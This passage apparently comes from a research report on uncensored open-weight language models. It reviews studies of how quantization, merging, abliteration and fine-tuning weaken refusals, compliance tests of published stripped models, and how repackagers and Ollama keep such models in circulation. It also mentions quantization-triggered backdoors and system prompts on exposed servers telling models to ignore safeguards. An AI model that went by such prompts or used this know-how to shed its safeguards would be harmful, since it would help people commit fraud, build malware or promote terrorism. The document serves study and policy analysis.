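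Most derivatives have one parent, but a merge has at least two, and each of those may also be a merge. A model can therefore have eight ancestors three generations back. Identifying all eight requires complete ingredient lists on seven model pages: the model's own, its two parents' and its four grandparents'. If even one of these lists is incomplete, an uncensored ingredient can go unnoticed. If each page has a 90% chance of being complete (an invented figure), the chance that all seven are is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

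A model's files show its general design, such as Llama's, but this doesn't reveal whether the model is a merge, because an average of two Llama models has the same design as either of them. Sokhansanj inferred model families from names, tags and configuration data, and warns that makers can conceal the family or leave it hard to determine. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of its entries, mainly repackaged copies of models with invented names.

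Even the precision of a file can be unclear. Of 8,608 entries, Sokhansanj could use 5,749 to study quantization after dropping those with ambiguous labels. Entries with no label had to be counted as full precision, although some surely were not.

### What rounding does to a weight

A weight can take one of 16 values when stored in 4 bits, or one of 256 when stored in 8 bits. Suppose the weights in a small group lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.237 is rounded to 0.2, an error of 0.037. With 256 values, the spacing is about 0.006 and the same weight is rounded to 0.235, an error of less than 0.002. The file also stores each group's range, which is why a "4-bit" file typically uses 4.5 or 5 bits per weight.

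Formats differ in how they round a model's weights. GGUF, a family of file formats for home computers, comes in many precisions. AWQ and GPTQ, methods that usually produce 4-bit models for graphics processors, run sample text through the model and try to preserve the calculations that matter most for that text. A possible weakness is that they preserve refusals less well if the sample contains few harmful requests.

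*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared these formats on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, as graded by a language model. The last column counts the versions that refused at least 10 points less often while the quality of their answers held up. It uses a different refusal score, so the two columns don't match exactly.

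| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals (percentage points) | Refusals lost, quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. Its refusal rate was 68 points lower than the original's, but its quality score rose by 8 points. That score measures how closely answers resemble reference answers. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model, so the rise probably reflects a flaw in the score. Anyone who checked only that score would have approved the file. Refusal rates fell less in Mistral 7B, by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ.

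Claude Sonnet 4 regraded 11,470 of the responses and agreed with the first judge on 90% of them. The regrading did not overturn any of the dangerous cases. However, no humans checked the grades, and the results may not apply to larger models.

The refusal direction had barely moved in the AWQ and GPTQ versions that Kadadekar examined, including the dangerous ones. But the versions that lost refusals also began their replies in more varied ways, without their stock openings. This fits the evidence from Llama 2-Chat that refusals depend heavily on the first few words, where a small error can switch the model from one opening to another.

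### Why the studies disagree

Quantization does not always weaken refusals. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, according to the summary in *Silent Alarm* (2026). *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found shifts in both directions. The standard 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at full precision. But it also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 3B became easier to push into a harmful answer once a reply had started to comply. A third model showed no significant change.

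Each compressed version's refusals shift by accident, in a direction that depends on exactly how the weights were rounded. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that even generic disturbances, such as random noise in the weights, may be enough to degrade safety. Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size has the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random numbers of equal size. Individual versions moved refusals by up to several points either way, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the effect, and half the real error was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points.

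The label "4-bit" is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior. In Kaya's tests, the common 4-bit GGUF format did not shift the behavior of Llama or Qwen, consistent with the small changes in the table, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen's. Results can also differ between studies of the same model and method. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant shift. The two studies used different software to make the files and different requests to test them.

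The word "quantization" also covers different procedures. *Q-resafe* (2025) separates methods that only round the weights from methods that also fine-tune the model, and tests the fine-tuning methods with useful, obedience-focused or openly harmful examples. If a model loses refusals after quantization that includes fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may be the cause.

Small tests also make the results harder to interpret. Kaya found no significant change in how often models compressed to 8 bits complied, but the verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of individual requests. If compression flips 10% of verdicts, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, about 10 verdicts change in a test of 100 requests, and chance alone can easily shift the compliance rate by 6 percentage points. With 1,000 requests, the comparable shift is about 2 points.

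### Choosing a copy without wanting an uncensored one

Someone who runs a 4- to 8-bit GGUF version of a model with known safety training can reasonably expect it to refuse much as the original does, though the evidence is weaker for large models. At 2 or 3 bits, or in AWQ and GPTQ versions of very small models, the loss of safety can be serious, and ordinary quality scores may not show it.

Merged models deserve more suspicion than rounded ones. Rounding disturbs a model that has had safety training, but a merge may also bring in a model that never had any, and the result depends on how strongly each ingredient changed the weights. If the model's page doesn't name all the ingredients, a user can't assume the merged model will refuse harmful requests. That may not matter much to someone who wants help with spreadsheets, but a school that plans to give the model to pupils should choose another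 one or test it properly.

A proper test sends the same requests to the original and the copy and compares how often each refuses. It should include harmless requests, because a copy that refuses more may simply have become less useful. It should also use the exact file the school will run, because testing only the full-precision version could miss problems that appear after quantization. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

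## Tests of uncensored models found on Hugging Face

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested models they had modified themselves. Those experiments show what a modification can do, but a hobbyist's edit may work less well, and a model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models that other people had already published. On average, those models answered most harmful requests, though many still refused some. The studies disagree much more about how many such models exist.

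### Twenty modified models and five originals

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or pages contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "roleplay". By September 9, 2025, he had found 8,608, or about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. He tested 20 modified models, and five originals for comparison, on the same 50 prompts. The modified models complied in part or in full with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the originals with 19.2%.

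Compliance varied considerably among both the original and the modified models. One original model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own reasoning model, complied with 39% of the prompts, so the other four must have averaged about 14%. About 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, which Sokhansanj counted as non-compliance. In roughly another 17%, they declined or otherwise failed to comply.

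Sokhansanj found no clear relation between a model's size and its compliance rate. A model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth out of the 20, ahead of many larger ones. But he had favored the largest and most recent models in each family. Judging by their names, all 20 had at least 14 billion weights, while the most common size among the 8,608 was about 8 billion. The test therefore provides little evidence about the small models that most people can run, or about the most popular ones, since he did not consider downloads when selecting models.

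The comparison with the originals is also loose, because only four of the 20 modified models clearly descend from one of the five originals, again judging by their names. The others were made from different models, which may have refused more or less often before modification. The 61-point gap is too large to come only from such differences, but it doesn't compare the same models before and after modification.

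### What the 50 prompts asked for

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj revised them. He avoided the standard public prompt lists because makers of uncensored models may have trained those models on them. Only three prompts were worded as jailbreaks, and the rest were plain requests.

Nearly half of the prompts concern matters that Chinese law regulates. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another asks for a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Few people outside China would call either request harmful. The original models, including Chinese ones, often answered prompts about social stability, which helped to raise their average compliance rate. In a category of plainly harmful instructions, including fraud, the original models complied with almost nothing, while the modified models complied with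 more than 75%. That category contains only three prompts, so the figure is rough.

Compliance rose least on prompts about bias, such as requests for racist or sexist arguments. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals care less about this category. The Llama 2 model that Gade and colleagues modified also refused requests for hate speech more often than most other requests. Some of these refusals may come from pretraining or from parts of the safety training that the usual modifications don't reach, but none of these studies tested the cause.

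### Checking the grader

Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the responses into six categories. The compliance rate is the share of responses in two of them, partial and full compliance. To check the sorting, he labeled 300 randomly chosen responses by hand and compared his labels with those of five language models.

| Grader | Same category as Sokhansanj | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
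| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-5's compliance labels differed from his in only one of 300 cases. Llama 3.3's labels differed in almost a third, so a study that relied on them could have reported very different compliance rates for the same responses.

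A weakness of the check is that the only human annotator had also finalized the prompts and defined the categories. A second person might have drawn the line between a refusal and a partial answer differently. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, posted a month before the final article, gave averages of 74.1% for the modified models and 18.8% for the originals. A six-point shift between two versions of the same study is a good reason to give little weight to a difference such as that between 75% and 80%.

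### Tracing uncensored models through their relatives

Searching for words like "uncensored" misses models whose makers don't use those words. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find such models through related models. One model's page, for example, didn't mention safeguards but listed a training data set known to contain harmful material. When they tested the model, it responded to 93% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase.

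The researchers built a graph in which each point was a model or a data set and each link recorded that one came from another. They described every point with a long list of numbers, based mainly on the text of its page and its declared parents. A neural network then combined each description with those of its neighbors:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ describes neighbor u, W is a grid of numbers that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ sets how much that neighbor counts. The α values for each point add up to 1.

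A simplified example uses a single number for each point, from 0 (safeguarded) to 1 (uncensored). Suppose a model's own page is uninformative and gets 0.5, its parent gets 0.9, and its training data gets 1. If these count for 20%, 30% and 50%, the model's new score is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87

The network would probably classify this model as uncensored, although nothing on its own page points that way.

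Lin and colleagues trained the network on 1,218 models they had labeled as uncensored, the same number labeled as safeguarded, and 171 labeled data sets. As of July 1, 2025, it classified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored. In tests on labeled models it hadn't trained on, it was right almost 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. But those labels came largely from model pages and a directory, so the 99% mostly measures agreement with what people had declared. Its mistakes include classifying Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored because the model's page warns about risky output.

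### Derivatives compared with their parents

To check the classifications, Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models made by each of four methods and added the models' parents. They tested 106 models, 84 of which were classified as uncensored, on 55 harmful prompts. The uncensored models responded to 69.3% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the safeguarded models. The next table compares the sampled models with their parents, a comparison Sokhansanj could make in only a few cases.

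| How the maker produced the model | Parents: no refusal phrase | Derivatives: no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration removed most refusals. Most of the merged and compressed models inherited their compliance from their parent models. Each row covers only 12 derivatives, too few to show that one method works better than another.

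These rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for 227 stock phrases. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models' responses averaged 4.24. If that average covers every response, at most 19% of them can have received the lowest score, because

0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.24

Yet 30.7% of the responses contained a refusal phrase, so GPT-4o must have rated at least 12% of the responses harmful to some degree even though they contained such a phrase. The true compliance rate may be closer to the 80% that Sokhansanj found with a better grader.

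The rate of responses without a refusal phrase varied by subject and was again lower for hate speech. The uncensored models gave such responses to 89% of prompts about malware but only 53% of those about hate, insults and violence.

### Two stripped models in a terrorism test

Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organization, tested 27 models in a 2026 pilot, 23 of them open-weight. Two were copies with their safety training removed, which other people had made and published. One complied with 89% of requests for help with terrorist activity, and the other complied with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned about the danger but still supplied the content.

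The organization graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 92 per model if it divided them evenly. A model that complies all 92 times could still have a true refusal rate of around 3%. More importantly, two models can't represent thousands, but they do show that at least some published copies refuse almost nothing, even on a subject that developers take seriously.

Wording also had a large effect on compliance in the pilot. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. A study that uses neutral prompts can therefore find a much higher compliance rate for a safeguarded model than a study whose prompts state a harmful purpose, and removing refusals will then appear to have a smaller effect.

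### How many uncensored models are there?

Published counts range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. They differ mostly because of what each one includes. The table also gives the figure for abliterated models from the NPR report, which the radio station WYSU (2026) also carried.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Models whose makers removed refusals, without merges or compressed copies | Published January 2024 to early March 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
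| Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | WYSU |
| 8,608 | Language models that match certain words, including compressed copies | Up to September 9, 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies and models that never had safety training | Up to July 1, 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| 12,360 | The 3,471 above, plus 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 data sets | Published January 2024 to early March 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |

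Compressed copies account for the largest differences between the counts. If one person removes a model's refusals and others publish the result in several compressed sizes, each size adds an entry, even though the refusals were removed only once. Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 of their 11,598 models as compressed copies, which leaves 2,951, or about 2,200 after also excluding the 744 merges. The survey by 10a Labs, the source of the first and last rows, implies roughly 1,960 originals in the 22 months before Heretic. The two counts of originals are fairly close, but this is partly by chance because the studies cover different periods.

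The 6,000 abliterated models probably include compressed copies too. 10a Labs found about 2.4 compressed copies per original. At that ratio, 6,000 entries would correspond to about 1,800 originals, well within its count of 3,471 for all methods.

Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, even if nobody removed any. Their list therefore includes the early research model GPT-J and the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, neither of which fits the narrower meaning of a derivative whose maker deliberately removed refusals. Sokhansanj's list includes the term "roleplay", which also appears on the pages of models that may refuse harmful requests as often as their parent models do.

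Sokhansanj also kept every language model that matched his search words, whereas Lin and colleagues rejected 32% of their candidates and 10a Labs rejected 30%. If a similar share of his 8,608 models were false matches, about 6,000 would remain. This estimate is rough because each team searched for different words.

Excluding compressed copies, there were about 3,500 uncensored models by March 2026. This count indicates how often people have removed refusals, while including the compressed copies gives the number of files available. Neither count gives the number of distinct models that have lost their refusals, because several people may modify the same one.

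### Growth and labels

Lin and colleagues counted 42 uncensored models published in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including compressed copies. 10a Labs reports a peak of 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. These figures suggest that total uploads grew slowly over that year, even though Heretic had nearly quadrupled the monthly number of originals. The comparison is loose because the two sources use different definitions, but it fits Sokhansanj's observation that growth was slowing in mid-2025, before Heretic came out.

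Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, or 16.52%, as not suitable for all audiences. The researchers conclude that the site should look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them. The low share suggests that visitors can't rely on the label, but it is partly due to the study's broad definition of uncensored models, which includes ordinary pretrained models that have little reason to carry an adult-content warning. Marking all 11,598 models would also only have informed visitors, since the label doesn't block downloads.

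### Why downloads are not users

The uncensored models Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, though about a tenth of them had no download figures. By comparison, a single safeguarded model, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million.

Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model works out to a total of about 179 million, more than four times as many. Much of the difference again comes from the definition, because seven general-purpose models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of the 179 million, and none of them is a derivative with its refusals removed.

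Hugging Face publishes downloads per model page, not per person, so repeat downloads can make the count overstate the number of users. Hosted services can make it understate that number, because an operator who downloads a model once and offers it through a website adds one download, however many customers use it. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that ran two versions of Dolphin under new names, had over 14,000 active users, according to figures on its Discord server that Lin and colleagues cite.

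Downloads may overstate the number of people who run uncensored models themselves and understate the number who use them through someone else's service. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on the marketplace OpenRouter, so he concluded that hosted use is rare and the error from it small. But Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran models from their list, so OpenRouter is probably a poor guide to hosted use.

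Downloads are also highly concentrated. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads Sokhansanj could track, and 20 accounts served 85.8%. 10a Labs cites the 60.6% as the share of models made by the top 5% of producers, but it is a share of downloads. The "5%" in the abstract of Sokhansanj's article seems to be a slip for "five", since 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 65 accounts can't have a smaller share than the top 20.

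### What compliance says about harm

A compliance rate is better evidence of harm for some requests than for others. A fake news story or scam message only has to be convincing and can be used as soon as the model writes it, but malware has to run, and instructions for making a weapon have to be correct. Most of Sokhansanj's prompts ask for persuasive, deceptive or discriminatory material, so his 80% compliance rate is more informative about fraud and propaganda than about weapons.

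Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues checked whether technical answers would work. GPT-4o's harm scores don't show this, since confidently written instructions could receive a 5 even if they contained a mistake that would make them fail. Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but his own evidence shows only that they rarely produced errors or nonsense.

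Tech Against Terrorism went further than the other studies by running web searches equivalent to each request and grading how much the model's response added to the results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it also assessed accuracy. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one response on these weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine produced accurate material that someone could act on. At most two of those nine could have been the stripped builds, so at least seven still had whatever safety training their developers had given them. A model with a low compliance rate can therefore still give a dangerous answer. The published results don't show how much more help the stripped builds gave than their standard counterparts, which one would need to know to judge the harm from removing refusals.

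A mediocre answer may also be useful to someone who can improve it. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers produced basic malware with an uncensored model and then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Testing each model separately would have missed this risk.

The available evidence suggests that people use uncensored models mostly for sex and role-play. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The first number is inflated because the researchers searched two directories of sexual chatbots, but it supports the suspicion that GitHub projects understate demand for sexual role-play. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models, mostly promoting applications. The listings show that criminals are interested in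 the models, but not that the models made any crime easier.

Researchers also disagree about which applications count as malicious. Lin and colleagues had two people review 229 GitHub projects and classified 14 of them (about 6%) as malicious, all of which were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs classified a quarter of its larger collection as malicious. Some sexual uses are plainly harmful however they are classified, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are accurate. For example, users of Muah.AI created role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, and when the company began removing the prompts, some users looked for ways around its rules.

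## Ollama, llama.cpp and the repackagers: how modified models persist

About two-thirds of the Hugging Face entries that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards are compressed copies, and most of the people who repackage the models did not remove the refusals themselves. They make these copies because free programs can run a compressed model on an ordinary computer. The copies also make a modified model harder to withdraw, since they remain available after the original page is deleted.

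### From research code to a routine installation

To use a file of weights, a person needs a runtime, a program that loads the weights into memory, splits the user's text into tokens, and runs the model to pick one token at a time until the reply is complete. The runtime also has to lay out each conversation in the format the model learned in training.

When Meta released the first LLaMA in early 2023, people needed specialist software and Nvidia hardware to run it. That March, the developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a runtime meant to run the model at 4-bit precision on a MacBook. He warned that he had written it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". The programmer Simon Willison used it to run the 7-billion-weight model on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-weight model the next morning. Willison (2026) credits Gerganov with starting the movement to run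 models locally. Hobbyists could already run models at home when Hartford published his first uncensored ones, two months after llama.cpp's release.

Models for llama.cpp come in the GGUF format, which puts the weights and a description of the model's design in a single file. The runtime reads both from that file, so the user doesn't have to assemble several pieces. GGUF replaced an earlier format that had design flaws (Willison, 2024). Many older model files used pickle, a general Python format that could run hidden code when opened, so a safer format matters when the uploader is an anonymous account.

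Ollama simplified the process further by letting a user who has installed it download a model from its online library and start it with one command. It also lets other programs send requests to the model, so someone can build a chatbot without knowing how the runtime works. In February 2026, Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, and the announcement included a promise to make local models easier for "casual users" to install.

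### Fitting 8 billion weights into a laptop

A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB at 16 bits per weight (8 × 16 ÷ 8) and 4 GB at 4 bits (8 × 4 ÷ 8), by the formula already used for Llama 3 and Kimi, though a real 4-bit file is closer to 5 GB. By the same formula, a very small model in Ollama's library with 135 million weights should take up 270 MB at 16 bits, and the library lists it at 271 MB.

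The runtime also needs memory for the conversation. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 131,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens adds roughly 1 GB. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can't hold the full-precision model alongside its operating system, but it can hold the 4-bit version with memory left over.

Compression also makes replies faster. To produce each token, the runtime has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights from memory. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second can run an 8-billion-parameter model at no more than about 6 tokens a second at 16 bits, which is slower than many people read, and about 25 at 4 bits.

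People who run models themselves mostly choose 4-bit files. The security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys surveyed publicly accessible Ollama servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 72% of the compression formats on those servers were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit.

### The repackagers

A repackager downloads someone else's model, converts it to formats such as GGUF, and uploads the result. The most detailed account of this work is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company found 17,727 candidates by searching Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and going through everything that 15 busy producers had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the candidates into originals, compressed copies, merges, malicious data sets and false matches.

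For January 2024 to early March 2026, the company counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. GPT-5 sorted the models, and no human checked its labels. If 5% of the models it labeled as copies were really originals, the true ratio would be 2.0. The count also leaves out copies stored outside Hugging Face.

The number of copies per original varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the busiest producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each on average. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two. Dolphin's Venice Edition, a commercial commission, had 73. Repackagers take requests and seem to follow demand. The largest account has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

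10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackage uncensored models, but three of them made 52% of the copies. The largest made 2,905, or 36%. The three may not all be independent, because the owner of the third-largest account describes himself as a member of the largest account's team. Those two accounts together made 40% of the copies.

Many of these copies come from general conversion services. The third account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including 364 uncensored ones. The company puts the uncensored share of his output at 6%, but 364 out of 26,000 is only 1.4%. It may have calculated such shares from a smaller sample, in which case its figure of 80% for the largest account is also doubtful. Someone who converts almost anything popular may include uncensored models without having any view on refusals.

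### Applications follow the easy route

The company filtered 44,705 candidate projects down to 1,643 GitHub applications built on uncensored models. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their introductory notes and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models available. The busiest producer's models have far more compressed copies than Dolphin's Venice Edition, but only 109 of the applications use them. The Dolphin family, which is easy to get through Ollama, is used by 499.

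10a Labs also relies on timing, because new applications began to multiply before Heretic increased the supply of models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since coding assistants improved quickly in 2025 and people may have been publishing more AI projects of every kind. A comparison with applications built on ordinary Ollama models would help separate these explanations, but the company didn't make one.

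The language model sorted the applications and labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious, judging by what they appeared designed to do. One user, for example, published a hacking chatbot and a malware generator based on the same Dolphin model.

The label doesn't show that anyone used an application to commit a crime, and the 1,643 projects average only about seven stars each (stars are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The sorting could also contain large errors. Suppose only 15% of the applications were malicious, and the language model correctly flagged 90% of those but wrongly flagged 13.5% of the rest. It would still flag 25% of all the applications, and nearly half of those flags would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, but the real ones are unknown without a human check.

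### What a takedown achieves

One of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. It had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, and picked models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account. Hugging Face can delete content and suspend accounts that break its rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, but the owner could also have closed it.

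The company writes that the models survive as copies elsewhere, though it doesn't count them. This is very likely true of most of the models, because the account had repackaged other people's models and the originals were on other pages. Anyone with the original can make another GGUF file using free software. But a few of the account's files may have been the last public copies of models their makers had already deleted.

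Copies of a model can spread within hours if people want it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. Microsoft could no longer withdraw the model, even though it owned it.

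10a Labs argues that repackaging makes the whole supply of modified models resistant to enforcement. This is convincing if a site removes one page at a time, but every page in the study's count was on Hugging Face, which could remove thousands of them with one policy change. Copies in Ollama's library would remain, as would any on ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, though the study didn't count them.

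The closest precedent for a mass removal involves image generators. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, many of which had been used to make nonconsensual pornography. It deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Hundreds of volunteers had organized to archive the models, helped by Civitai's advance notice and a program that uploads models in batches.

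About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on the largest alternative site. Others may have survived on private drives or smaller sites. The 5,000 that reappeared were harder to find because the archivists gave them names like "Test model", and visitors needed a separate website to identify them. The ban did not eliminate the models, but it probably reduced casual use.

Users can look up a model on the archive's website by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a platform could use hashes to block exact copies of a banned model. But when a repackager converts the model to another precision, the file and its hash change, so hash matching would miss the converted version.

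### Torrents and hard drives

In a peer-to-peer network, users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central page to delete. A file remains available as long as someone who has it stays connected. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes an open-source peer-to-peer network for model weights, which its makers promote as a way to rely less on Hugging Face. The article repeats the makers' description and gives no independent evidence that many people use the network.

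In a 2026 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, users discuss keeping models on portable hard drives in case governments restrict downloads. One keeps a second copy in another building. Another says someone has built a search site for peer-to-peer copies of language models, and a third advises using it only as a last resort and checking each file's hash against the original. The thread is evidence that some people are preparing for restrictions, but not of how common this is. The posters are mainly worried about losing ordinary models rather than uncensored ones.

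A 5 GB model file fits on a cheap memory stick, and a runtime can use it on a computer that never goes online. Nobody can count these private copies. Researchers have documented copying between public accounts and sites, but larger claims about peer-to-peer distribution rest mostly on announcements and anecdotes.

### Servers left open to the internet

Researchers can see some of the models that owners have exposed to the internet, often perhaps by accident, but not those running on private computers. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to everyone, and a common way of installing it on servers does this by default. It has no built-in password check, so a stranger who finds an open server can run the model on the owner's hardware. Strangers can also add or delete models, so the owner may not have chosen the ones on the server.

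SentinelLABS and Censys found a total of 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for most of the observations. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,000 on an average day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Home connections and rented servers can also change address, so one machine may be counted several times. Headlines about 175,000 servers therefore greatly overstate how many are open at any one time.

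At least 201 of the hosts that SentinelLABS observed (about 0.1%) had a standard "uncensored" system prompt with instructions to ignore safeguards. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters article carried by Carrier Management (2026). They judged that 7.5% of the prompts they could read might enable harmful activity, a much broader category that includes scams and harassment.

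Neither figure measures the share of servers running uncensored models. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a safety-trained model may keep refusing despite the prompt. A server running an abliterated model with an ordinary prompt wouldn't be among the 201. Xu and colleagues recorded the names of the models on each server but don't report how many were uncensored. The ten most common names, which made up about a third of their model observations, all belong to ordinary models such as Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. The other two-thirds are spread over some 26,000 names, so the share of uncensored models could be substantial.

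Exposed servers aren't typical of local use. Many belong to businesses or to developers testing software, while a person who wants an uncensored model for private role-play has no reason to expose it to the internet. The scans are better evidence of how little anyone supervises self-hosted models. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for almost a fifth of the hosts, which makes it hard to know whom to contact about abuse. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a 2025 survey of self-hosted services, also found over 100,000 of them outside the major hosting providers.

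### What users gain and what developers lose

Privacy is the strongest reason for an ordinary person to run a model locally. A therapist may not be allowed to send notes to an outside company to be summarized, but a local model can summarize them on the therapist's own computer. This protection depends on setting up the software properly, because an exposed server connected to an organization's documents could reveal them to anyone who asks the model.

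Running a model locally avoids subscriptions and usage limits but may not save much per token, even for someone who already owns a suitable computer. A laptop that uses 60 watts and produces 25 tokens a second makes 90,000 tokens an hour. At $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, that hour's electricity costs 1.8 cents, or about $0.20 per million tokens. Venice charges the same for a million tokens of input to its general uncensored model, though hosted services often charge more for output.

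A local model also keeps working if a company withdraws its service or a government blocks it, as happened with overseas access to Fable 5. Hugging Face similarly argues that public institutions can use open models on domestic hardware and rely less on foreign suppliers. The company benefits from this view, but public institutions do depend on those suppliers.

As with Hartford's argument about ownership, none of these advantages requires removing a model's refusals. But a model on a private computer runs without a host's filters and monitoring, so its own refusals are often the only safeguard, and an uncensored copy lacks them.

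Developers also lose the ability to recall a model once others have copies of it. A study of Ollama servers gives some idea of how well voluntary updates work instead. Xu and colleagues tracked five security flaws in Ollama for which a free fix was available. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had updated by the end of the study. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of those owners may have updated under a new address, so the true rate could be higher. These owners had a good reason to update because the flaws put their own machines at risk, while someone with an uncensored model has no such reason to replace it with a version that refuses more.

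## gpt-oss: removing refusals compared with adding capability

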